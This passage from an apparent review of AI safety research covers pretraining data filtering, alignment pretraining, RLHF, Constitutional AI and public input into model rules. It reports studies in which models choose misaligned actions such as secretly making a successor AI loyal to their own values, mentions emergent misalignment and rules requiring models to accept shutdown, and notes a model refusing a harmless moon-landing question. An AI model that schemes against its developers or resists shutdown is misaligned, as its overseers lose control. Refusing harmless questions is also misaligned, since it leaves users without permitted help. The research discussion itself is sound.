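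Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three concepts, one of which is toxicity. If the directions are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, each pair has an entanglement of 0.5. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also shifts it by half a unit along each of the other two directions. If toxicity's direction is instead nearly at right angles to the others, say 80 degrees from the line each lies on, its entanglement with each is only 0.17, so an engineer can suppress it with much less damage to the other two concepts. But this arrangement forces those two closer together, raising their entanglement with each other to 0.94.

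In a tiny model with 12 features in four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as Li and colleagues added examples. They reasoned that because toxicity is rare in C4, it may also be entangled with unrelated concepts. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations did detect toxic text somewhat better when the training data included 4chan.

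The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Steering pushes the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
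|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. With more than 10% 4chan text, steering helped less.

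The steering figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the C4 model's. A fairer comparison is between strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model, which did about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training results are better evidence, since the two models lost almost the same amount of general ability.

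The experiment did not include a model trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit could come from the extra text or its informality. The scores also come from Perspective, which has tended to rate African American English as more toxic, so a model could lower its score partly by avoiding the dialect. The study did not check for this.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful page but change how the page presents it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, scored sample web pages for harm from 0 to 5, following the researchers' instructions. Two systems that were cheaper to run then scored the whole collection, and each page received the higher of the two scores.

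The researchers changed the pages with high scores in several ways. Another language model, Llama 3.1, rewrote harmful pages to explain the risks, producing about 100 billion tokens of new text. It turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant politely declines a request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. The researchers also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. As the finished model writes, a program can discard any draft that the model would likely follow with the tag.

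Together, the changes reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard ability tests did not fall, although the model refused some harmless requests.

One troubling published example of rewriting starts from an archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption states that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent tells a child about a "very difficult and sad picture". The researchers wanted rewriting to preserve historical facts, but the part printed in the paper omits the city, the year and the souvenir trade, and offers reassurance instead. It attributes lynching to racism and "a lack of understanding and respect". A historian or a descendant of the victims might well consider the plain caption less harmful.

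### When to start

Maini and colleagues used their altered data from the beginning of training. Some of the same researchers later tested other starting points in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model got the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Two others learned from safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of training, then got the altered data. A fourth learned only from safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering out all the harmful text.

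When the models generated text in the ordinary way, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models, straight after pre-training and after instruction training. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe straight after pre-training. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics, which can weaken safeguards even though the material is harmless. After that, starting at 20% gave the best results.

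Starting at once was better when the program that discards drafts was in use, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. But against deliberate attacks that used automatically generated text designed to break safeguards, the program worked best with models that had started at 20% or 60%.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn lessons about harm, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started later also saw less of the altered data, but quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the safest model was often one that saw an intermediate amount. However, the margins of error mostly reflect repeated sampling from the same models, so a small gap between starting at 20% and 60% could still be due to chance differences in training.

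### Stories about well-behaved AI

The text used to train language models includes a lot about AI, such as film plots in which it turns on people and research papers on how it might deceive them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. The other two got ordinary web text plus invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training data.

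The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developer's official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers intend.

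| Training data | Questions based on articles | Held-out questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out textbook questions matter most. For each article-based question, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations, so a good score could simply mean that the model remembered them. They generated none for the textbook questions, and the relative improvement was just as large. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the kind of answer that Claude presents as good.

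A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on ordinary web text came close to that rate, and the one trained with added stories of bad behaviour matched it, so neither showed much preference. This weakens the idea that gloomy writing about AI makes models misbehave, but the evidence that good examples help is much stronger.

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the safety part of the post-training mostly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at the same situations as the test might have closed much of the gap.

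The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also improved, and ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in their experiment with 4chan posts.

Developers may not need to repeat pre-training from scratch to use this method. The researchers also tried adding good examples only during the last 1% of pre-training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the equivalent model that had seen good examples throughout. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 47% when they were added late and to 45% when they were included throughout.

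Choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task, but Tice and colleagues point out their models were not capable enough for a more realistic test. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general.

### Unsafe images

Stability AI's filtering of the LAION data raises the same question for images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filtering achieves in *No Safe Dose*. They trained versions of the same image model on collections of up to about 8 million AI-generated pictures with different shares of unsafe images. They identified unsafe images using LlavaGuard, an automatic classifier with nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts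 meant to elicit unsafe images.

When none of the training images were unsafe, 16.6% of the generated pictures still were. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so filtering mainly protects against people looking for such pictures. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

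The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of generated pictures were unsafe when the collection held 8 million images, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. Developers can therefore expect similar results from removing a given fraction of the unsafe images in a collection of either size.

Friedrich and colleagues call the result at 1.2% a 17-fold amplification of the unsafe training data, because 20.6% is about 17 times 1.2%. That is misleading, since the unsafe training images added only four percentage points, and most of the unsafe pictures would have appeared without them.

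The researchers tried to eliminate the remaining 16.6%. Keeping only images that four different classifiers all labelled safe reduced the figure to 13.6%, while using filtered real images from the web raised it to 23.1%. Changing the text encoder, the part that processes the prompt, lowered it to 9.6%. The model can apparently combine harmless elements into an unsafe image, which no filter on individual training images will prevent.

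Later training also reduced the benefit. After it was fine-tuned on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, the model with the cleanest training data produced unsafe output 25.3% of the time, up from 16.6%. It was still safer than the models trained on data that included unsafe images, but by a smaller margin.

The researchers could not legally use child abuse images, so the study did not measure how far removing them from LAION-5B would stop a model from producing new ones.

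### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering worked well against dangerous biology and poorly against toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is because dangerous biology depends on knowledge, while toxicity depends on propensity, or what a model tends to do. Precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents can't produce the facts, even if it would comply with a request for them. Insulting someone takes only common words and a general sense of how people quarrel, both of which a filtered model still learns.

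The medical experiment supports the first half of this proposal. The results of Li and colleagues and of Sam and colleagues support the second half, because models trained only on clean text were harder to correct or less safe. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering harmful text did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

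But filtering did change some of the models' tendencies. It reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' models, and removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the held-out questions from 40% to 22%. The evidence better supports a narrower version of the proposal, that filtering can shift a model's tendencies but doesn't make the shift hard to reverse. Even so, examples of good behaviour shifted the model further than removing discussion of AI did.

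Filtering out knowledge does not always work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review research on models that anyone can download. They cite one study that found a form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and another in which filtering out a narrow scientific topic gave no lasting protection. They suggest that filtering works best when it removes an entire field. The review has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*, so its general agreement with the proposal is not independent support.

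The image results only partly fit this pattern. Nudity, which a model can generate only if its training data included it, increased steeply with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to that share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that those categories depend more on context. Fine-tuning on safe images also brought back much of the unsafe output, whereas harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

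Some harms involve both knowledge and propensity. The meaning of a coded insult is a precise fact that few documents explain, so filtering out those documents might keep a model from learning it. The model would be unable to use the insult, but it would also fail to recognise it when someone else did. Computer security is harder still, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

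None of these studies directly compared filtering out knowledge with filtering out behaviour. A direct test would start with one collection of text, filter out a field of knowledge for one model and a type of behaviour for another, and then try to undo both with the same amount of fine-tuning. For now, the case for intervening in pre-training is strongest when the danger comes from specialised facts and outsiders can alter the model. For behaviour, the better results came from combining well-chosen pre-training data with later correction.

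### Who defined the harm

Each experiment needed someone or something to draw the line between harmful and harmless, and the researchers mostly took that line from elsewhere.

| Study | What counted as harmful | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Toxic text | Perspective, a company's scoring tool |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge related to biological threats | Subject experts who wrote the WMDP-Bio test |
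| Rathi and Radford | Medical text, as a stand-in | The researchers, with language models doing the labelling |
| Maini and colleagues; Sam and colleagues | Pages with a high harm score | GPT-4o-mini, following the researchers' instructions |
| Tice and colleagues | Actions that go against developers' intentions | Claude Opus 4.5, drawing on writers about AI safety |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Images in nine categories | LlavaGuard, with three other classifiers as a check |

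Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone consulted the people who would bear the harm. The closest to an exception are the human annotators who rated text for Perspective and ToxiGen, but they applied categories that others had written.

This matters less for biology than for the other subjects. Nearly everyone would be a victim of an engineered pandemic and wants to prevent one, and judging which facts are dangerous takes expertise. Publishing a detailed list of those facts for discussion could also help an attacker. Still, people who teach or work in biology could tell a developer which useful answers a model can no longer give after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues say they adopted the existing test as their target and did not try to settle where the boundary should lie in real use.

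Toxicity is different because people targeted by abuse often know more about it than a general classifier does. Their advice might be more valuable given Li and colleagues' finding, because if some abusive text should stay in the training data, someone has to decide how much, and about whom. The study tested different amounts, but the targets depended on what 4chan's users had posted.

The questions about AI behaviour also reflect a political judgement. In the example about a successor, the good AI follows its developer's specification. A model could pass this test and still harm people if the specification did not account for their interests. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that developers with bad values could also use their method, and they leave the choice of values to other research.

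The definitions will also be hard to revisit. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the toxicity measurements exactly. OpenAI and Anthropic can likewise withdraw GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.5.

### What developers disclose

Developers have remained vague in their reports about what data they remove. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the successor to its original Gemma models, describes using the same techniques as for those models to filter out certain personal information and reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

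By 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had stated precisely what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed, or how they evaluated the result. Casper and colleagues report that without these details, it is hard to work out why filtering succeeded in some models and failed in gpt-oss.

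Developers have a fair reason to keep some details of a biology filter secret, but that reason does not apply to the share of documents removed, the effect on ordinary health questions, or who wrote the definition. Secrecy is even harder to justify for a toxicity filter, because the people the text describes are among those best able to find the filter's mistakes.

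## Ratings, written rules and public input after pre-training

Developers disclose little about what they filter out before pre-training, but some publish the rules a finished model is supposed to follow. A chatbot learns how to behave during post-training, so someone has to decide which answers are good. Paid raters, company staff, other language models and, in a few experiments, members of the public have all helped decide this.

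### How human ratings train a chatbot

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The process starts with a crowdworker, who chats with a model and picks one of the two answers it offers at each turn. To teach helpfulness, Anthropic asked workers to pick the more helpful and honest answer. To teach harmlessness, it asked them to try to get harmful answers from the model, for instance by requesting help with a bank robbery, and to pick the more harmful one. The researchers then treated the other answer as the better one. Their main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

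Nobody can compare every answer a chatbot might give, so the researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the workers' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores implies a probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that workers made.

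The chatbot then practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot so that it earns higher scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. In effect, training maximises

average score − β × D,

where D measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

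This step can turn a modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and the original model gives each half the time. An accurate reward model scores the blunt answer about 0.405 points higher. If training reaches the best possible balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by e^(0.405/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 57, and the chatbot gives the blunt answer 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who preferred the gentle answer would hardly ever see it, just as a majority vote on toxicity labels leaves out the views of people who disagreed.

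### Replacing raters with written rules

Later in 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model does much of the judging. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers provocative prompts, criticises its own answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the researchers train it on the rewritten versions. It then produces pairs of answers, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle. These picks replace the crowdworkers' choices about harm, but people still compare answers for helpfulness, and the rest of the process stays the same.

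In one early version, the judging model had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) quote this instruction in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and cite an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs a tenth as much as paying people to do it.

Written rules are also easier to debate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this case by contrasting a short list that anyone can read with the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But a word such as "polite" still needs interpreting, and the judging model's interpretation depends on its earlier training. Narrower rules leave less room for interpretation. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, earlier research found that a few general principles were enough to make an assistant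 relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

### Who decided what "harmless" means

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not define helpfulness or harmlessness for their raters: "We simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit." They wanted to test a training method rather than settle what the words should mean. They also thought human ratings were most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down, and they hoped to benefit from diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd".

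Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. They vetted these workers, who were based in the United States, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than on their judgement of harm. On some 320 comparisons, the workers and the researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, although the researchers suspected that this sample was harder than most. Workers also often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

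The researchers also shaped the result by choosing the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true, because a refusal is often the safest answer and the least useful. The mix therefore affects how a chatbot balances the two, though larger reward models were less sensitive to it.

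Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object to nearly every part of this arrangement:

- Leaving the definition to crowdworkers produces inconsistent standards and signals that the developer has not committed itself to any.
- Asking which answer is "less harmful" accepts some harm as long as the alternative is worse.
- Politeness and friendliness are poor stand-ins for harmlessness, and they can conflict with wisdom or ethics.
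- Ratings of single answers overlook harms that arise from how people and institutions use a system, such as those on Shelby and colleagues' list.
- The method may reduce hate speech in Western settings and do much less in places with fewer resources.

Their underlying argument, taken from system safety engineering, is that no design choice inside the software can by itself make the software safe. They accept that feedback training has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety and ethics.

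The complaint about "less harmful" is the weakest of these. A rater has to choose between the answers on the screen, both of which may be harmless, and many such choices push the model towards better answers. The complaint about wider harms is much harder to address. A rater can judge which of two persuasive political messages is more honest, but the danger may be that somebody sends a million versions, each fitted to one voter. No instruction would let the rater see that danger in a single conversation.

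Developers have some replies. The 2021 paper that proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as goals admitted that the words were partly subjective, and said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Bai and colleagues also showed that the training worked as they intended. Raters found it harder to provoke the trained models into harmful answers, and the larger models did at least as well after the training on most tests of ability. A method that reliably moves a model towards whatever the raters prefer is valuable even if the first raters were badly chosen, because a developer can replace them.

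### Rules chosen by a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried changing who wrote the rules instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data.

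Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

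Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks, along with proposals they thought they could not implement through a constitution. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. A chatbot that can send emails does have the means, so the proposal would now be harder to dismiss.

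To choose among the statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. For a statement s, the measure multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

Suppose 90% of one group agrees with a statement, but only 20% of a second group, half the size of the first, does. About 67% of all participants agree, so the statement would pass a majority vote, but its consensus score is 0.18. The researchers accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. If two groups agreed at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 85% for a statement to reach the cut-off.

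Staff then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and being easy to understand, and it included a rule that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities. It mostly described good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's mostly listed things to avoid. Anthropic had borrowed from documents such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while most of the public's rules seem to have been the participants' own.

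Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The last two rows of the table come from human raters and use Elo points, a scale from chess on which only the differences between scores matter.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
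| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the company's model about 53% of the time, which is a barely significant difference. It is slightly uncertain which model the gap favors, because the score is labeled "harmfulness" in the paper's table but "harmlessness" in its text. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

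When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. The public model declined more often to give political opinions, so its answers matched those of Americans less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The participants had asked for a model that does not share political opinions, so the poorer match may mean that the model was following their rules.

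The result on bias shows that the wording of a constitution matters. It is weaker evidence that public participation itself matters, because a company lawyer or a disability organisation could have suggested the same accessibility rule, and because the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The vote did show that a representative group wanted that rule, which the company had not written.

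Both models were research prototypes, but the study had a small effect on a released model. In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic stated that it had added a principle from the study, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### Ratings from many countries

The participants in that experiment all lived in the United States. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. These people held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a sliding scale. The researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, and let people choose the topic of the others.

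PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Anthropic treated workers' choices as interchangeable in its early ratings, but with PRISM a researcher can check whether a model that pleases people in Britain also pleases people in South Africa. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. Nearly all the conversations were in English, so people who use chatbots only in other languages had little influence.

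PRISM is a research resource and did not itself change a released model. A developer could train a model on it, but would first have to decide how much weight to give each country.

### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. It used pilot studies with about 1,000 people for some of the changes described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a fuller attempt to use public input.

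The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers based on its interpretation of the Model Spec, and agreed with participants about 80% of the time.

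If that figure counts pairs of answers, random ranking would already score 50%. The model that applied the rules had also been trained on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. High agreement therefore does not mean that four-fifths of the public endorses the document.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants afterwards whether the proposals reflected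 what they had meant.

Internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. Participants' views had differed most from the Model Spec on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused a popular request to allow political messages tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

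OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the resulting edits went into the Model Spec on 12 September 2025. Their effect on users is harder to establish, because the study did not test whether a released model behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also states that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind it.

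### Company rules in 2026

The Model Spec has since grown into a ranked set of rules. Users and developers can override its defaults, such as the usual tone of an answer, but not its hard rules, which include limits on helping with serious physical harm. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also draws on feedback forms and public criticism. The release notes list updates through August 2026, when OpenAI revised the guidance on relationships between chatbots and teenagers.

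The company's main argument for detailed rules is that greater intelligence will not settle questions of value. A more capable model can solve a mathematical problem from a short instruction, but "be helpful and safe" leaves open which requests it should refuse. If that were the only rule, people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, and it applies equally to who writes them.

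In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but it did not describe a public vote like the one in 2023.

Microsoft AI followed in September with a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and centres on keeping humans in control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. People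 outside the company can object before then, but Microsoft will decide what to revise.

Human control can mean different things in such documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. A rule that a model must obey its operator and accept shutdown keeps some human in charge, but it gives no say to a person whom a lender or employer turns down with the model's help.

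Published rules let outsiders check whether a company keeps to its own standards. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution in 84% of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules in 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, such as avoiding political manipulation. For these figures, a model from the same company judged the answers, so an answer could pass because the judge misread the rule in the same way as the model being tested. The test also doesn't measure whether the rules are good.

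### Participation inside companies

Most AI products never go through a public exercise of this kind. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice with what practitioners do. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, UN bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

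In the survey, 58% of respondents said they had involved typical users. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% thought their system affected it. Similarly, 32% thought their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. The most common reason for involving anyone was to understand their needs, and only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or a product's ease of use, after its purpose had been fixed. None of the interviewees had worked out that purpose with users or affected people. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared mainly about bad press.

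The survey covered many kinds of AI product and recruited most of its participants through a paid online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for large AI companies. The general pattern is probably right, since even the interviewees, who were unusually interested in participation, described little of it. Delgado and colleagues found something similar in academic projects, where lack of time and money is a more likely explanation than commercial pressure.

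Public participation is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to a hospital or a city. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that participation usually works in a specific setting, where people know what a system will do and whom it will affect. A model that can draft contracts, give medical advice and write jokes has no such setting, so asking a thousand people how it should behave tends to produce rules as general as "be respectful".

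They suggest adding a layer between the general model and particular products. In health care, for example, nurses, patients and hospitals could govern shared data, tests and rules that every medical product built on the model would use. People would then participate where they have relevant experience. The developer would still make decisions about the underlying model, including its pre-training data, and a medical group could not easily change these afterwards.

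### Consultation as cover

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation points to people's involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them any power over it. They also observe that much participation in machine learning is simply work. This was true of the crowdworkers who rated answers from Anthropic's model. They influenced what the model was trained to treat as harmful but had no say in what the company did with it.

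Some researchers who run public consultations share the worry. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could distract from decisions about how a company is organised and governed. Their participants did not discuss those decisions and could only propose rules for a chatbot that Anthropic had already decided to build.

The usual reply is that limited input is still better than none. Claude 3 offers some support for this, since it gained a rule on disability that its developer had not written. OpenAI also released its survey data and explained some of its refusals, which a company looking only for good publicity could have avoided. Overruling participants does not prove bad faith either. The participants had judged answers one at a time, without considering how tailored political messages could affect an election, and most of the people those messages would target were not in the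 survey.

But organisations seldom have to choose between limited input and none. The same budget could pay for a smaller panel with a binding vote on one subject, such as how a chatbot responds to people in distress. Consultation does harm when it replaces a stronger claim on the decision, as in Amsterdam, where officials credited a council with valuable input after ignoring its advice to stop. A reasonable test is whether participants could have forced a change that the organisation did not want. By that test, both the Anthropic experiment and the OpenAI survey were only consultation, and neither company should cite them as public approval of its rules.

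### Minorities and countries that disagree

A binding vote would raise a different problem, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule for this reason. That description is a little unfair, because group-aware consensus lets a large opinion group block a statement, although this protects only the groups that the software finds.

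Suppose a minority makes up 5% of each opinion group, and every member rejects a statement that 95% of the others support. Agreement in each group is still about 90%, which gives a consensus score of 0.81, and the statement goes into the constitution. Wheelchair users, Muslims or speakers of African American English could be in this position. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their analysis cannot show whether any such group objected to the adopted rules. The public did adopt a rule for disabled people, but that depended on the majority's goodwill.

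When countries disagree, the choice of sample can change the result. If 80% of Americans and 40% of people elsewhere wanted a chatbot to answer a certain question, a survey in which a third of the participants were American, as in OpenAI's, would find 53% in favour. If Americans instead made up about 4% of participants, their share of the world's population, support would fall to 42% and the decision would go the other way. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them for later research.

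The company has suggested that future work could produce several sets of defaults. That would suit differences over tone or how frankly to discuss sex. It would work badly where the majority in a country wants a chatbot to insult a minority or withhold health information from it. Members of that minority need some rules that a national majority cannot overturn, which is a reason to keep human rights documents among the sources of a constitution. A private company currently decides which rules have that status, and OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change higher-ranking rules.

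## The dispute over technical AI safety: the International AI Safety Report and its critics

Written rules make a chatbot safer only if the model follows them. Researchers in technical alignment try to make models behave as intended by changing or testing the models themselves. Their critics reply that a model could follow its rules perfectly and still be part of an unsafe system. A 2025 reply to the International AI Safety Report is one of the fullest statements of that criticism.

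### The Report and its second edition

Governments commissioned the Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. It covers general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) and sorts its risks into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as bias or loss of control; and systemic risks, such as lost jobs and environmental damage.

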